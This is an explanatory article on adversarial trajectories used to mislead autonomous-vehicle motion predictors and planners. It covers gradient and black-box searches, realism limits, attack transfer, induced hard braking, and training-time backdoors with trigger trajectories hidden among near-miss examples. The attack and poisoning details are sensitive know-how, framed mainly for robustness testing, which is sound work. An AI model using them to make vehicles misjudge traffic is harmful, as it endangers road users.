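# Adversarial Trajectories Against Motion Prediction and Planning in Autonomous Vehicles

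## How an autonomous vehicle predicts and plans, and where an attacker can interfere

An adversarial trajectory is a path that an attacker chooses for a road user, usually a car, so that a nearby autonomous vehicle misjudges what will happen next or steers into danger. Better-known attacks on self-driving cars put stickers on road signs or feed false signals to a laser scanner. In this attack, the other car is real and the sensors measure its position correctly. The failure occurs later, in the autonomous vehicle's forecast or plan.

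Some of the research treats these attacks as a security threat, since a hostile driver might try them. Much of it uses them for testing, because a deliberate search for the worst case can find failures that are hidden in an average over ordinary traffic.

### One scene, from sensing to braking

*On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes an autonomous vehicle (the ego vehicle) on a highway with another car in the next lane. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detect the other car several times a second. Tracking software joins those detections into a trajectory, the sequence of the car's positions over time. A trajectory predictor uses this recent history to forecast where the car will go in the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a path for the ego vehicle to avoid the other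 car's predicted positions, and the control software turns that path into steering and braking.

Suppose another car is going straight, but its driver follows a path with small, computed deviations that make the predictor forecast a lane change across the ego vehicle's path. The planner brakes to give way. Braking is the right response to that forecast, but on a highway it may cause a rear-end collision. The other driver is the adversary, and the car is the adversarial vehicle.

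The predictor takes the last few recorded positions of every road user in view, and some models also use heading, speed or a map. It outputs a list of future positions for each road user. Zhang and colleagues gave their models two to three seconds of history and had them forecast the next three to six seconds, depending on the dataset. Some predictors return several possible futures with a probability for each, and for these Zhang and colleagues scored the most probable one. The calculation runs again at every time step, so one bad forecast may last only a moment.

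The two usual measures of a forecast are average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE). Write $p_t$ for the true position at step $t$, $\hat{p}_t$ for the predicted one, and $T$ for the number of steps in the forecast. Then

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{p}_T - p_T \rVert .$$

Suppose a car drives straight through (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0), in metres, where the second number is the distance to the left. The forecast is (10, 0.3), (20, 1.2) and (30, 3.0). The three errors are 0.3, 1.2 and 3.0 metres, so the ADE is 4.5 / 3 = 1.5 metres and the FDE is 3.0 metres. Lanes in the urban datasets that Zhang and colleagues used are about 3.7 metres wide. If the car is in the middle of its lane, the lane line is 1.85 metres away, so the last forecast point is in the next lane.

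If the same errors point forward instead, the forecast becomes (10.3, 0), (21.2, 0) and (33, 0). ADE and FDE stay the same, but a planner would have no lane change to brake for. Both metrics measure the size of an error but not its direction, which is why Zhang and colleagues also measured deviation to the left, right, front and rear. Benchmarks also report ADE and FDE as averages over a test set, so a model with a low average can still have a very large error in the worst case.

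### Separate modules and end-to-end planners

The scene above describes a modular system, in which engineers build perception, prediction, planning and control as separate parts. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), credits this design with clear objectives for each part and failures that are fairly easy to locate. The design is weak where the parts connect. A detector may score well on measures that have little to do with planning, and a predictor may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. These connections also help an attacker, because the predictor takes in a short list of coordinates, including those of the attacker's own car.

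An end-to-end planner is a jointly trained network that goes from sensor data to a planned path. Early systems were close to black boxes that turned images into steering. Modern ones keep a good deal of structure inside, as Guan and colleagues stress, but they are still end-to-end because training adjusts all of that structure to improve the final plan.

Four of these planners appear repeatedly in research on adversarial traffic. UniAD puts detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning into one network. Its stages pass information along as "queries", learned vectors that can carry more about an object than a bounding box. *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), which introduced UniAD, says this reduces the build-up of errors from one stage to the next. VAD describes the scene as vectors instead of a dense grid, which makes it much faster, according to *Unifying Language-Action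 Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026). *SparseDrive* (2024) reduces the camera images to two sets of items, nearby road users and map elements. It then forecasts paths for the other road users and the ego vehicle together, and selects a safe one for the ego vehicle. *DiffusionDrive* (2024) plans with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into an answer through many small corrections. It needs fewer corrections because it starts from typical paths.

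UniAD and SparseDrive still forecast what other cars will do. An adversarial trajectory may mislead them too, but only through the images their cameras capture. Testing this requires producing images of the adversarial vehicle from every camera angle in every frame, which is much harder than editing coordinates.

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "end-to-end" differently. Its driving agents receive a ready-made list of numbers that gives the ego vehicle's heading and speed and lidar-based information about its surroundings. Results on such agents are weak evidence about planners that work from camera images.

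### nuScenes, and two ways of testing a planner

Most of the studies use nuScenes, a dataset that the self-driving company nuTonomy (later Motional) released in full in 2019. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. The team picked the scenes by hand from about 15 hours of driving, favoring dense traffic, rare objects and potentially dangerous situations. Human annotators marked road users with three-dimensional boxes at half-second intervals in the recordings. Zhang and colleagues gave their predictors two seconds of history on nuScenes, or four positions, so an attacker has only four points to move to change the forecast.

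nuScenes never had an official planning task. It became the default place to compare planners anyway, according to Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, a retrospective from Motional. The comparison is open-loop: the planner receives a recorded scene and proposes a path, and the score depends on how far that path lies from the one the human driver took and whether it would hit anything. The proposal changes nothing in the recording. In closed-loop testing the ego vehicle carries out its plan in a simulator, and the next thing the planner receives depends on what it has just done.

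Planners can score well in open-loop tests on nuScenes with little or no use of sensor data. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) reports that a small network given the ego vehicle's past path and speed, but no camera or lidar data, had an average error about 20% lower than that of planners with full perception. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that when planners receive the vehicle's speed, acceleration and heading, these inputs largely determine the planned path, and sensor data matters less.

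A planner that ignores other cars will look perfectly robust to a hostile one if it is tested without controlling the vehicle, which complicates research on adversarial vehicles.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven planners on open-loop displacement error and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive's Driving Score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. UniAD had the lowest displacement error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest Driving Score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had the highest Driving Score, 65.9, with an error of 0.92 metres. The rank correlation between error and Driving Score was −0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven planners.

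Part of the problem is the choice of open-loop measure. Wang and colleagues also looked at NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores four-second plans on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving, though over only eight planners. A well-designed open-loop score may therefore rank planners sensibly for ordinary traffic, but it cannot show what happens after a planner makes a mistake. An adversarial vehicle mostly tests what open-loop testing leaves out, which *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists as accumulating errors, interaction between road users, and recovery.

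Closed-loop results also need careful interpretation, because crash counts depend partly on how the simulator moves the other cars. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark built from recorded traffic, the ego vehicle drives freely while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. If the ego vehicle brakes for no reason in such a simulator, the car behind will hit it, even where a human driver would have slowed down.

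### How much the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's internals, calculate how a small shift in each position of the adversarial vehicle would change the forecast, move the positions in the most damaging direction, and repeat. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the model's outputs, and has to submit many candidate paths and keep improving the best ones. *DTP-Attack* (2026) needs even less information. This "decision-based" attack needs to know only whether a path had the desired effect (for example, that a car going straight is now classified as changing lane), not how close a failed attempt came.

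An attacker who cannot query the target model can search for a path using a surrogate, a stand-in model, and hope that the path transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

Researchers also use surrogates for convenience. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) has full access to a camera-based planner, but trains a surrogate that plans from the true positions of road users as seen from above. The search can then work directly on the adversarial vehicle's path, without camera images. A study's use of a surrogate therefore doesn't show that the attack works without access to the target.

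The attacker also needs more than knowledge of the model. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker must predict how the surrounding traffic will move over the next few seconds, compute a path for that period, and then drive it exactly, probably with software controlling the car.

### Attacking a finished model, or the data before it

These attacks all happen at inference time, when the model is already trained and the attacker changes only what the model observes. The model's weakness arose from ordinary training on untampered data, so the attacker can exploit only the errors that a search finds.

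A training-time attacker uses data poisoning, which means altering the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The aim here is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. The attacker chooses both the behaviour and the trigger, which can itself be a trajectory. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the ego vehicle swerves left when two cars overtake it at the same moment, one on each side.

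Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker works for an outside firm that annotates driving data and can alter the dataset, but doesn't know or control the training method. As evidence that such outsourcing is common, they point out that nuScenes credits the company Scale AI for its labels. This shows how much developers rely on outside annotators, but does not suggest that anyone tampered with nuScenes. Fong and colleagues note that Scale AI's own quality checks were undocumented, and that the nuScenes team ran many manual and semi-automated checks on top of them.

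| | Inference-time attack | Training-time backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The path of a vehicle near the ego vehicle | Some of the training data, and later one or more vehicles near the ego vehicle |
| When | After training | Before training, and again when driving the trigger |
| What ordinary tests show | Good average scores, because the test data rarely contain such a path | Good average scores, because the model behaves normally without the trigger |
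| What kind of remedy applies | Training on hard examples, or detecting and smoothing suspicious paths | Checking data and labels, searching the model for triggers, or retraining on clean data |

The third row is almost the same in both columns, and a good test score rules out neither problem. A worst-case search distinguishes them better. Adjusting a nearby car's path to make the model fail has a fair chance of exposing a natural weakness, but a search that moves only one car will not find a trigger that requires two.

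The demonstrations in both lines of work took place in simulators, not on public roads. Zhang and colleagues reproduced their attack on Baidu Apollo 6.0, an open-source driving system, in the LGSVL simulator, and Chen and colleagues ran theirs in the MetaDrive simulator. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists adversarial and backdoor attacks as separate threats to planning. It includes collisions among the dangers of adversarial attacks and malicious plans among those of backdoor attacks.

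### One generator, three uses

A program that generates trajectories for surrounding cars puts out positions over time. Nothing in those positions settles what they are for.

Adversarial trajectories can serve as a stress test for a planner. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) first runs the planner through replayed traffic and records its route. A prediction model trained on real traffic then generates several paths for one nearby car, and the method selects the path that scores best on a combination of plausibility, smoothness and likelihood of collision with the recorded route. The nearby car follows that path in a second run. The test produces a list of the planner's failures and does not change its weights.

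The same paths can be used as training data once each is paired with a correct response. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* tries to compute a safe escape from each attack, discards the attacks that have none, renders the rest as realistic video and trains the planner further on the result.

Pairing a trajectory with a harmful response instead poisons the training data. Chen and colleagues insert trigger trajectories into the training set, replace the ego vehicle's action with a dangerous one and change the reward to match. Unlike a stress test, a trigger does not have to be difficult for the planner, only distinctive, and the attacker would prefer it to look ordinary to other road users.

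Chen and colleagues found that a poisoned agent also swerved when only one car overtook, so they added near-misses of the trigger to the training data, each with the correct action. These examples teach the agent to swerve only in response to the exact trigger, but individually they look just like the ones a careful developer would add to make the planner safer. As a result, the poison is much less likely to be revealed by testing whether the planner responds properly to strange traffic, or by checking whether the dataset includes strange traffic with sensible responses.

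## Perturbing a vehicle's recent path to cause a wrong prediction

The simplest trajectory predictor assumes that a car will keep the velocity it had between its last two recorded positions. Suppose those positions come every 0.5 seconds and the car is driving straight along its lane. Moving the last position 0.2 metres to the left makes the car appear to drift left at 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 m/s. Over three seconds, that speed adds 1.2 metres to the initial 0.2, so the forecast is 1.4 metres too far left.

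If the attacker also moves the second-to-last position 0.2 metres to the right, the leftward speed doubles to 0.8 m/s and the forecast is off by 2.6 metres. For a car in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane, that error puts the forecast position well inside the next lane, although the car never strayed more than 0.2 metres from its normal path.

Real predictors are neural networks and use more positions, but they also have to work out a car's speed and direction from a few points and project them several seconds ahead. Small shifts do the most damage when they all push the prediction in the same direction. Random errors rarely do this, so an attacker has to search for shifts that do. In *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026), random noise changed the error of two recent predictors, QEANet and LAformer, by only about 1 to 2%.

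### What the attack maximises

Zhang and colleagues built such a search in 2022, with limits meant to keep the resulting path realistic. It starts from a recorded scene and takes one car as the adversarial vehicle. It adds a small shift to each of that car's recent positions, recalculates any speeds that depend on them, and adjusts the shifts to make the forecast as wrong as possible. If $\Delta$ stands for the whole list of shifts, the attack looks for

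$$\max_{\Delta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(\hat{P}_k(\Delta),\, P_k\big).$$

Here $K$ is the number of consecutive forecasts the attacker wants to spoil, $\hat{P}_k(\Delta)$ is the $k$-th forecast made from the shifted positions, $P_k$ is the path the vehicle then took in the recording, and $f$ measures the error.

For $f$ the attacker can choose ADE, FDE or the average deviation in one of four directions:

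$$D_r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat{p}_t - p_t)\cdot r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is an arrow of length one that points left, right, forward or backward from the car's true direction of travel. Take the forecast from the previous section whose points lay 0.3, 1.2 and 3.0 metres too far left. Its leftward deviation is 1.5 metres, its rightward deviation is −1.5 metres, and its forward and backward deviations are zero. To fake a lane change to the left, the attacker maximises leftward deviation. Maximising backward deviation makes a car at steady speed appear to brake.

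### Keeping the path realistic

Zhang and colleagues allowed each position to move by at most 1 metre, because an unlimited search would put the car somewhere unrealistic. A typical car is about 1.7 metres wide, so when centred in a 3.7-metre lane it has about 1 metre of room on each side.

They also limited speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which each acceleration changes. For each quantity they took the mean and standard deviation over a dataset and allowed values within three standard deviations of the mean. The limits therefore differ a good deal between the three datasets in the study:

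| Dataset | Setting | History and forecast | Limit on forward acceleration or braking | Limit on sideways acceleration | Limit on its rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | City streets | 3 s and 3 s | 9.9 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² | 3.2 m/s³ |
| NGSIM | Highways | 3 s and 5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² | 0.9 m/s³ |
| nuScenes | City streets | 2 s and 6 s | 2.6 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² | 1.1 m/s³ |

When a set of shifts breaks any limit, the attack multiplies all of them by the largest number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 that brings the path back within every limit. The check includes three recorded positions on either side of the altered stretch, so in the opening example the car has to be back on its original line half a second after the single 0.2-metre shift. Its sideways speed goes from 0 to 0.4 to −0.4 m/s and back to 0, and its sideways acceleration goes from 0.8 to −1.6 to 0.8 m/s². The largest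 change in acceleration is 2.4 m/s² in half a second, or 4.8 m/s³.

On Apolloscape, $\theta$ would be about 0.66, which reduces the shift to 13 centimetres and the forecast error after three seconds to 0.9 metres. On nuScenes, $\theta$ would be 0.22, which reduces the shift to 4.5 centimetres and the error to 0.3 metres. One sudden sideways jump is therefore a poor attack under these limits. The search can also find paths that drift out and swing back over several positions, which can produce a larger error for the same acceleration.

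The limits still allow very odd driving, though. An Apolloscape path can pass the check with braking of 9.9 m/s², which is an emergency stop on dry road. Positions recorded every half second also don't show what the car does in between. With positions every 0.1 seconds, the same 0.2-metre shift would imply a sideways speed of 2 m/s and an acceleration of 20 m/s².

In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) reran the attack at that finer spacing on the Trajectron++ predictor. The ADE rose from 0.115 to 3.07 metres, but the average acceleration along the altered paths was 49 m/s², about five times gravity. The attack used limits drawn from the data, but these still allowed paths that no car can drive. For this reason, later attacks search over acceleration and steering instead of positions.

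### Searching with gradients, and without them

With white-box access, the attack uses projected gradient descent. It starts with random shifts, scales them to fit the limits and runs the predictor on the altered history. It then computes the gradient, which is the error's sensitivity to each position, and moves every position slightly in the direction that increases the error. The attack repeats this cycle up to 100 times and keeps the path that caused the largest error.

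"Projected" refers to the step that brings the shifts back within the limits. In the standard version, described by Schumann and colleagues, this step moves to the nearest permitted set of shifts. Scaling is cruder because if one position breaks a limit, the shifts at all the others shrink too. It is easy to compute but can miss stronger attacks that the limits allow, so the errors that Zhang and colleagues report may understate the worst case within their own limits.

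Some predictors contain steps with no usable gradient, and an attacker may not have access to the model's internals. For these cases the study used particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the predictor's output. The attack moves ten candidate paths, called particles, through the space of possible shifts. In each round, every candidate keeps some of its previous motion and is pulled towards the best path it has found and the best path any candidate has found. The attack then runs the predictor on each new path and scores the result.

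On Apolloscape, the two searches caused very similar errors, though the gradient search found smaller shifts because it moved positions less in ways that had no effect. Zhang and colleagues attribute the similar errors to the small size of the problem, since the attacker adjusts only a few two-dimensional positions within tight limits. (An attack on an image has to adjust thousands of pixels.) Keeping a predictor's internals secret is therefore weak protection if an attacker can still run the model many times.

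### How wrong the forecasts became

The study tested three predictors: FQA, which uses positions; GRIP++, which uses positions and heading; and Trajectron++, which also uses quantities such as speed and acceleration and can take a map. Only nuScenes had the maps Trajectron++ needs, so the version with a map was tested only on that dataset, for a total of ten combinations of predictor and dataset. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 scenes at random from each dataset and ran all six versions of the attack on each combination.

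Averaged over everything, a white-box attack on a single forecast raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%. The individual results vary widely. Each cell here gives the ADE in metres before and after the attack:

| Predictor | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
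| Trajectron++ with map | no map | no map | 2.69 → 6.81 |

The average of the ten errors doubled, from 3.9 to 7.8 metres. The headline percentage is higher, probably because the models with the smallest starting errors had the largest relative increases. Some starting errors were also large. GRIP++ on NGSIM was off by 7.29 metres on average before the attack, and its forecasts fell well short of where the cars went. After an attack that tried to push the forecasts too far forward, they were still 3.76 metres short.

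The directional results are a better indication of danger. The average sideways deviation reached 2.03 metres and the average deviation along the road 3.84 metres. In 62.2% of attacks the average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, half a lane width, which Zhang and colleagues treat as the point where a real effect on driving becomes likely. That threshold makes sense for sideways errors but has no special meaning for errors along the road, whose effect depends on the gap between the cars. The 62.2% figure seems to include both kinds of error.

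Much smaller shifts still worked. On Apolloscape, shifts of up to 0.2 metres per position raised ADE by 86% and FDE by 80%, and 27% of attacks passed the 1.85-metre mark. With a 1-metre limit, ADE rose by 239% and FDE by 206%, and 53.6% of attacks passed the mark. Cutting the limit to a fifth removed only about two thirds of the added error. Shifts of 20 centimetres are also hard to tell from ordinary driving.

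The attack is weaker when it must spoil every forecast over three seconds. ADE on Apolloscape then rose by 142% instead of 239%, the average sideways deviation fell from 2.49 to 0.95 metres, and only 22% of attacks exceeded 1.85 metres. The constant-velocity example shows why. A position 0.2 metres to the left makes the car appear to head left, but when the car returns to its line half a second later, the next forecast points right. To keep the forecast pointing left six times in a row, the car must move another 0.2 metres left each time. By the sixth forecast it is 1.2 metres from its line, which breaks the 1-metre limit and brings it closer to a real lane change.

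When Zhang and colleagues removed half and then all of the other road users from the Apolloscape scenes, the errors under attack stayed about the same. This helps an attacker, who has to plan a path before knowing what the surrounding traffic will do. In 75 scenes, the researchers gave the attack only GRIP++'s own forecasts of the other road users' movements, and the resulting errors were 95% as large as with perfect knowledge of those movements.

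The type of scene did affect prediction error. Where cars accelerated or braked by more than 1 m/s² on average, ADE was 31% higher without an attack and 20% higher with one. These scenes are mostly turns at junctions and stops at stop lines, where a car's last few positions give little indication of what its driver will do next. For example, none of the three predictors forecast a car stopping at a stop sign.

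### Accuracy, maps and robustness

Trajectron++ was the most accurate predictor in ordinary traffic, counting its map version on nuScenes, but it lost that lead under attack. FQA had the smallest error under attack on both Apolloscape and NGSIM, although it was the least accurate of the three predictors on Apolloscape without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues attribute FQA's greater robustness to which parts of the history each model uses. FQA bases its forecast mainly on the last two positions, so shifting earlier ones has almost no effect, and the limits on acceleration restrict how far an attacker can move the last two. Trajectron++ uses the whole history to estimate speed and other quantities, which helps when the history is unaltered but gives an attacker more positions to exploit. However, FQA does badly on bends because it mostly extends the latest direction of travel.

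Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, give a more extreme example of accurate models failing under attack. They ran three models on live data from an Audi Q8 test car at junctions in Ingolstadt, without letting the models control the car. Average errors were below 0.1 metres in normal operation. A single-step gradient attack raised the final error to roughly 2 to 3 metres, and ten steps of projected gradient descent raised it to between 5 and 8 metres. However, the models were predicting the test car's own path, and the attack altered all 97 of their input values, including the car's speed and the shape of its lane. A hostile driver nearby could change only a few of these.

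Map input should help against a hostile driver, who can change the car's recorded positions but not the road. A model that relies partly on the map gives less weight to those positions, so shifting them has less effect. The evidence from the 2022 study is inconsistent. Its text states that the map reduces average displacement error (ADE) by 22% in normal traffic and 31% under attack, but the errors in its results table give reductions of 49% and 22%. According to the table, the attack added 4.1 metres of error with the map and 3.4 metres without it. The version with the map was still more accurate under attack, but only because its error in normal traffic was much lower.

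A later experiment, in *DTP-Attack*, supports the idea better. It counted an attack as successful if the altered path stayed within limits on vehicle dynamics and moved the forecast far enough to suggest a different manoeuvre. On nuScenes, the attack succeeded against Trajectron++ in 78% of scenes without a map and 41% with one. The map helped, but the predictor was still far from safe.

### Whether a path that fools one predictor fools another

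Zhang and colleagues also used each of the three predictors as a surrogate, computing paths on it and feeding them to the other two, all on Apolloscape. Of these transferred paths, 90% increased the second model's error by at least some amount. To measure how much, the researchers divided the error on the target by the error on the surrogate and averaged the result over the six measures:

| Path tested on | Computed on Trajectron++ | Computed on GRIP++ | Computed on FQA |
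|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 64.7% | 60.8% | 100% |
| GRIP++ | 39.5% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Trajectron++ | 100% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

These percentages are ratios of errors, not success rates. Even with no attack, Trajectron++'s errors are about 8% of FQA's errors under attack, so the 16.5% for paths computed on FQA is a weak effect.

The top of the scale shifts as well. FQA's errors under direct attack are only about 67% as large as those of Trajectron++. A path computed on Trajectron++ and tested on FQA scored 64.7%, so it did FQA almost as much harm as a path designed for it. (Both reference figures are rough, because they come from average errors and not from individual scenes.)

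The perturbed paths transferred well to FQA, moderately to GRIP++ and badly to Trajectron++. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Trajectron++ is a difficult target because it uses more features of the history, and a path computed on a simpler model disturbs only some of them. This is plausible, but with three models trained on one dataset, we can't separate the effect of the extra features from that of other differences between the models.

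### From a wrong forecast to hard braking

A forecast error matters only if the planner acts on it. Zhang and colleagues examined an Apolloscape scene in which the adversarial vehicle drives alongside the ego vehicle, in the lane to its right. Without an attack, GRIP++ correctly predicts that the adversarial vehicle will go straight, with a sideways error of 0.18 metres. The attack moves each position by at most 0.5 metres to maximise leftward deviation over three seconds. This raises the average leftward error to 1.27 metres, about seven times as much.

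That is less than half a lane width, but it is an average, and in the first three forecasts the predicted path crosses the ego vehicle's path. The researchers applied the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, which require the ego vehicle to give way by stopping before the crossing point. Stopping there takes a deceleration of 12 m/s², more than Apollo's settings allow in normal driving and more than most road cars can manage. The ego vehicle would brake as hard as it could for a car that was staying in its lane. A predictor retrained to resist such attacks still forecast a crossing, but stopping for it required a deceleration of only 6 m/s².

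The 12 m/s² figure was calculated from one scene, not measured on a braking car. The researchers also built a fake lane change for the full Apollo 6.0 system in the LGSVL simulator. Apollo's own predictor, which uses two seconds of history at ten positions per second, also forecast a lane change. According to the project's website, *Prediction-ADV*, the simulated car braked hard. This shows that the attack can make a complete driving system brake, but not how often, since the study reports no success rate for Apollo.

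Two other scenes from the same study use GRIP++ and a 1-metre limit. In one, the adversarial vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane along a path that makes it appear to be going straight. The rightward error rises from 0.61 to 1.22 metres, and the ego vehicle detects the lane change 2.5 seconds late. In the other, a car about 10 metres ahead varies its speed slightly, and the backward error rises from 0.22 to 2.99 metres. One predicted path is only half as long as it should be, so the planner slows the ego vehicle to avoid a car that is not stopping.

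The hidden lane change is the most worrying of the three cases because the ego vehicle loses the time it needs to avoid a real danger. Unnecessary braking also creates a danger, but the driver behind may be able to avoid it. The path in the hidden lane change is also smooth for most of its length, and the defences that Zhang and colleagues tried did not help.

### Tests on newer predictors

FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++ were among the best open-source predictors available for the 2022 study, but they date from 2019 and 2020. Much of the later work still uses them. *DTP-Attack*, published in 2026, tests only GRIP++ and Trajectron++.

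In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test on newer models. They trained four predictors (Wayformer, AutoBot, ADAPT and FJMP) on recordings from German roundabouts and used gradients to attack all but FJMP, which prepares its data in a way that blocks gradients. Their attack alters acceleration and steering, so its paths are more realistic than those of 2022. The score was the error of the best of each predictor's six forecasts, which favors the predictor.

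With shifts of up to 1 metre, AutoBot's error still rose from 1.6 to 14.5 metres and Wayformer's from 1.4 to 10.2 metres. ADAPT's rose only from 1.7 to 2.3 metres, or 34%. Wayformer had been the most accurate of the four on these roundabouts, so the results for these newer models again show that a more accurate model is not always more robust. Training data also affected robustness. A version of AutoBot trained on Argoverse 2, a larger and more varied dataset recorded mostly in the United States, was much less accurate on normal roundabout traffic, but its error rose only from 5.0 to 9.3 metres under attack.

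Attacks also appeared to transfer almost perfectly between these models, and Schumann and colleagues conclude that an attacker might not need access to the target. But the errors in AutoBot, Wayformer and FJMP may instead have come from something common to all the altered paths, such as the smoothing that the method applies to every path. An attack that exploits a particular model's weaknesses should work best on that model and cause larger errors when the limit is looser. AutoBot's error, however, was 14.48 metres with a limit of 0.25 metres and 14.49 metres with a limit of 1 metre, and it was practically the same when the path had been computed on ADAPT or Wayformer. Running the predictors on smoothed paths with no attack would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

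ADAPT's good result does not hold everywhere either. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Trajectron++ on two datasets, with a limit of 0.25 metres. On the roundabouts, the error rose from 0.12 to 4.99 metres for Trajectron++ and from 0.54 to 0.66 metres for ADAPT. On left turns recorded in a driving simulator, ADAPT's error rose more, from 1.17 to 1.87 metres, compared with 0.47 to 0.66 metres for Trajectron++.

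Both models had also trained on nuScenes for the left-turn tests, which may be why Trajectron++ was much more robust there than on the roundabouts. A predictor's robustness evidently depends on its training data and the test traffic as well as its design, so a result from one dataset is a poor guide to the same model's performance on another.

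## Later attacks on predictors: drivable paths, realistic futures and less access

An attack that edits recorded positions may produce a path that no car could drive. Even a drivable path may leave the car badly placed for the manoeuvre its driver had planned, so the "wrong" forecast could come true. The attacker also needs the predictor's gradients, or at least a score for every path tried. Researchers have worked on all three problems since 2022. Their attacks are more realistic than the first ones, but much weaker in some tests.

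### Searching over steering and speed

In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argued that limits drawn from dataset statistics are too coarse to keep a path drivable. They pointed out that nuScenes contains accelerations above 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. Zhang and colleagues allowed only 2.6 m/s² on nuScenes, so this criticism doesn't apply to their limit. A stronger criticism is that positions half a second apart don't show what the car does in between.

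Their attack first draws straight lines between the recorded positions and works out the acceleration and curvature (how sharply the path bends) that a car would need to follow them. It then adjusts these values until the path is one a real car could drive and still passes through the recorded positions.

The attack then searches over accelerations and curvatures instead of positions. The kinematic bicycle model, a simple model of how a car moves, converts these into a path, from which the predictor makes a forecast. Both steps are differentiable, so an attacker with white-box access can calculate how a slightly sharper turn at any moment would change the forecast. The search uses projected gradient descent to increase the forecast error, with penalties for hitting other road users, straying too far from the original path and exceeding the limits of a real vehicle.

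A change in steering affects every later position. If a car travelling at 10 m/s follows a left curve with a radius of 100 metres for one second, its sideways acceleration is 10² / 100 = 1 m/s². After that second, the car is 0.5 metres to the left of its original line and points about 6 degrees away from it. If the driver then straightens the wheel, the car drifts another metre to the left every second. An attacker who edits the steering therefore has to steer the car back to its line and can't move it there at once, as an attacker who edits positions could.

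The tests used all 150 validation scenes of nuScenes and two predictors: Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, a model in which any road user's state at one moment can directly influence another's at a different moment. Cao and colleagues compared their attack with the position search of Zhang and colleagues, both in its original form and with the limits of a real vehicle in place of dataset statistics. They ran their own attack in two versions. One holds the car's position, speed and heading at the moment of the forecast (its "final state") to the recorded values, and the other lets them change. The table gives the ADE in metres:

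| Predictor | No attack | Position search | Position search, real vehicle limits | Control search, final state fixed | Control search, final state free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

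Between 9 and 14% of the paths from the original position search broke the limit on curvature. Imposing real vehicle limits brought this to zero, but the attack then added at most 7 centimetres of error, perhaps partly because its scaling step is crude. The control search also kept every path within the limits, and it raised the error by 15 to 32% with the final state fixed and by 70 to 85% with it free. The predictors therefore remained vulnerable to attacks that stay within realistic limits.

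The gap between the last two columns is harder to interpret. If the attack changes the car's position and heading, the recorded future may no longer be a path the car would take. Part of the measured error would then come from the predictor correctly following the altered trajectory.

The paths looked fairly ordinary, and people in a small study judged only 4.4% of them to break traffic rules. The attack could also distort forecasts for nearby cars, though much less than the forecast for the adversarial vehicle itself. Paths computed for a predictor with a map transferred well to the version without one, and vice versa, at 77% or more on a normalised scale. Cao and colleagues also report some transfer between AgentFormer and Trajectron++.

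They then connected a predictor to two planners, one that follows fixed rules and one that uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly computes the best short plan under a model of the car. All other cars replayed their recorded movements. When the ego vehicle followed a single six-second plan to the end, it crashed in 26 of 150 scenes with the rule-based planner and in 10 with the MPC planner. When it replanned every half second, and the attack had to spoil six forecasts in a row, the counts fell to 12 and 7.

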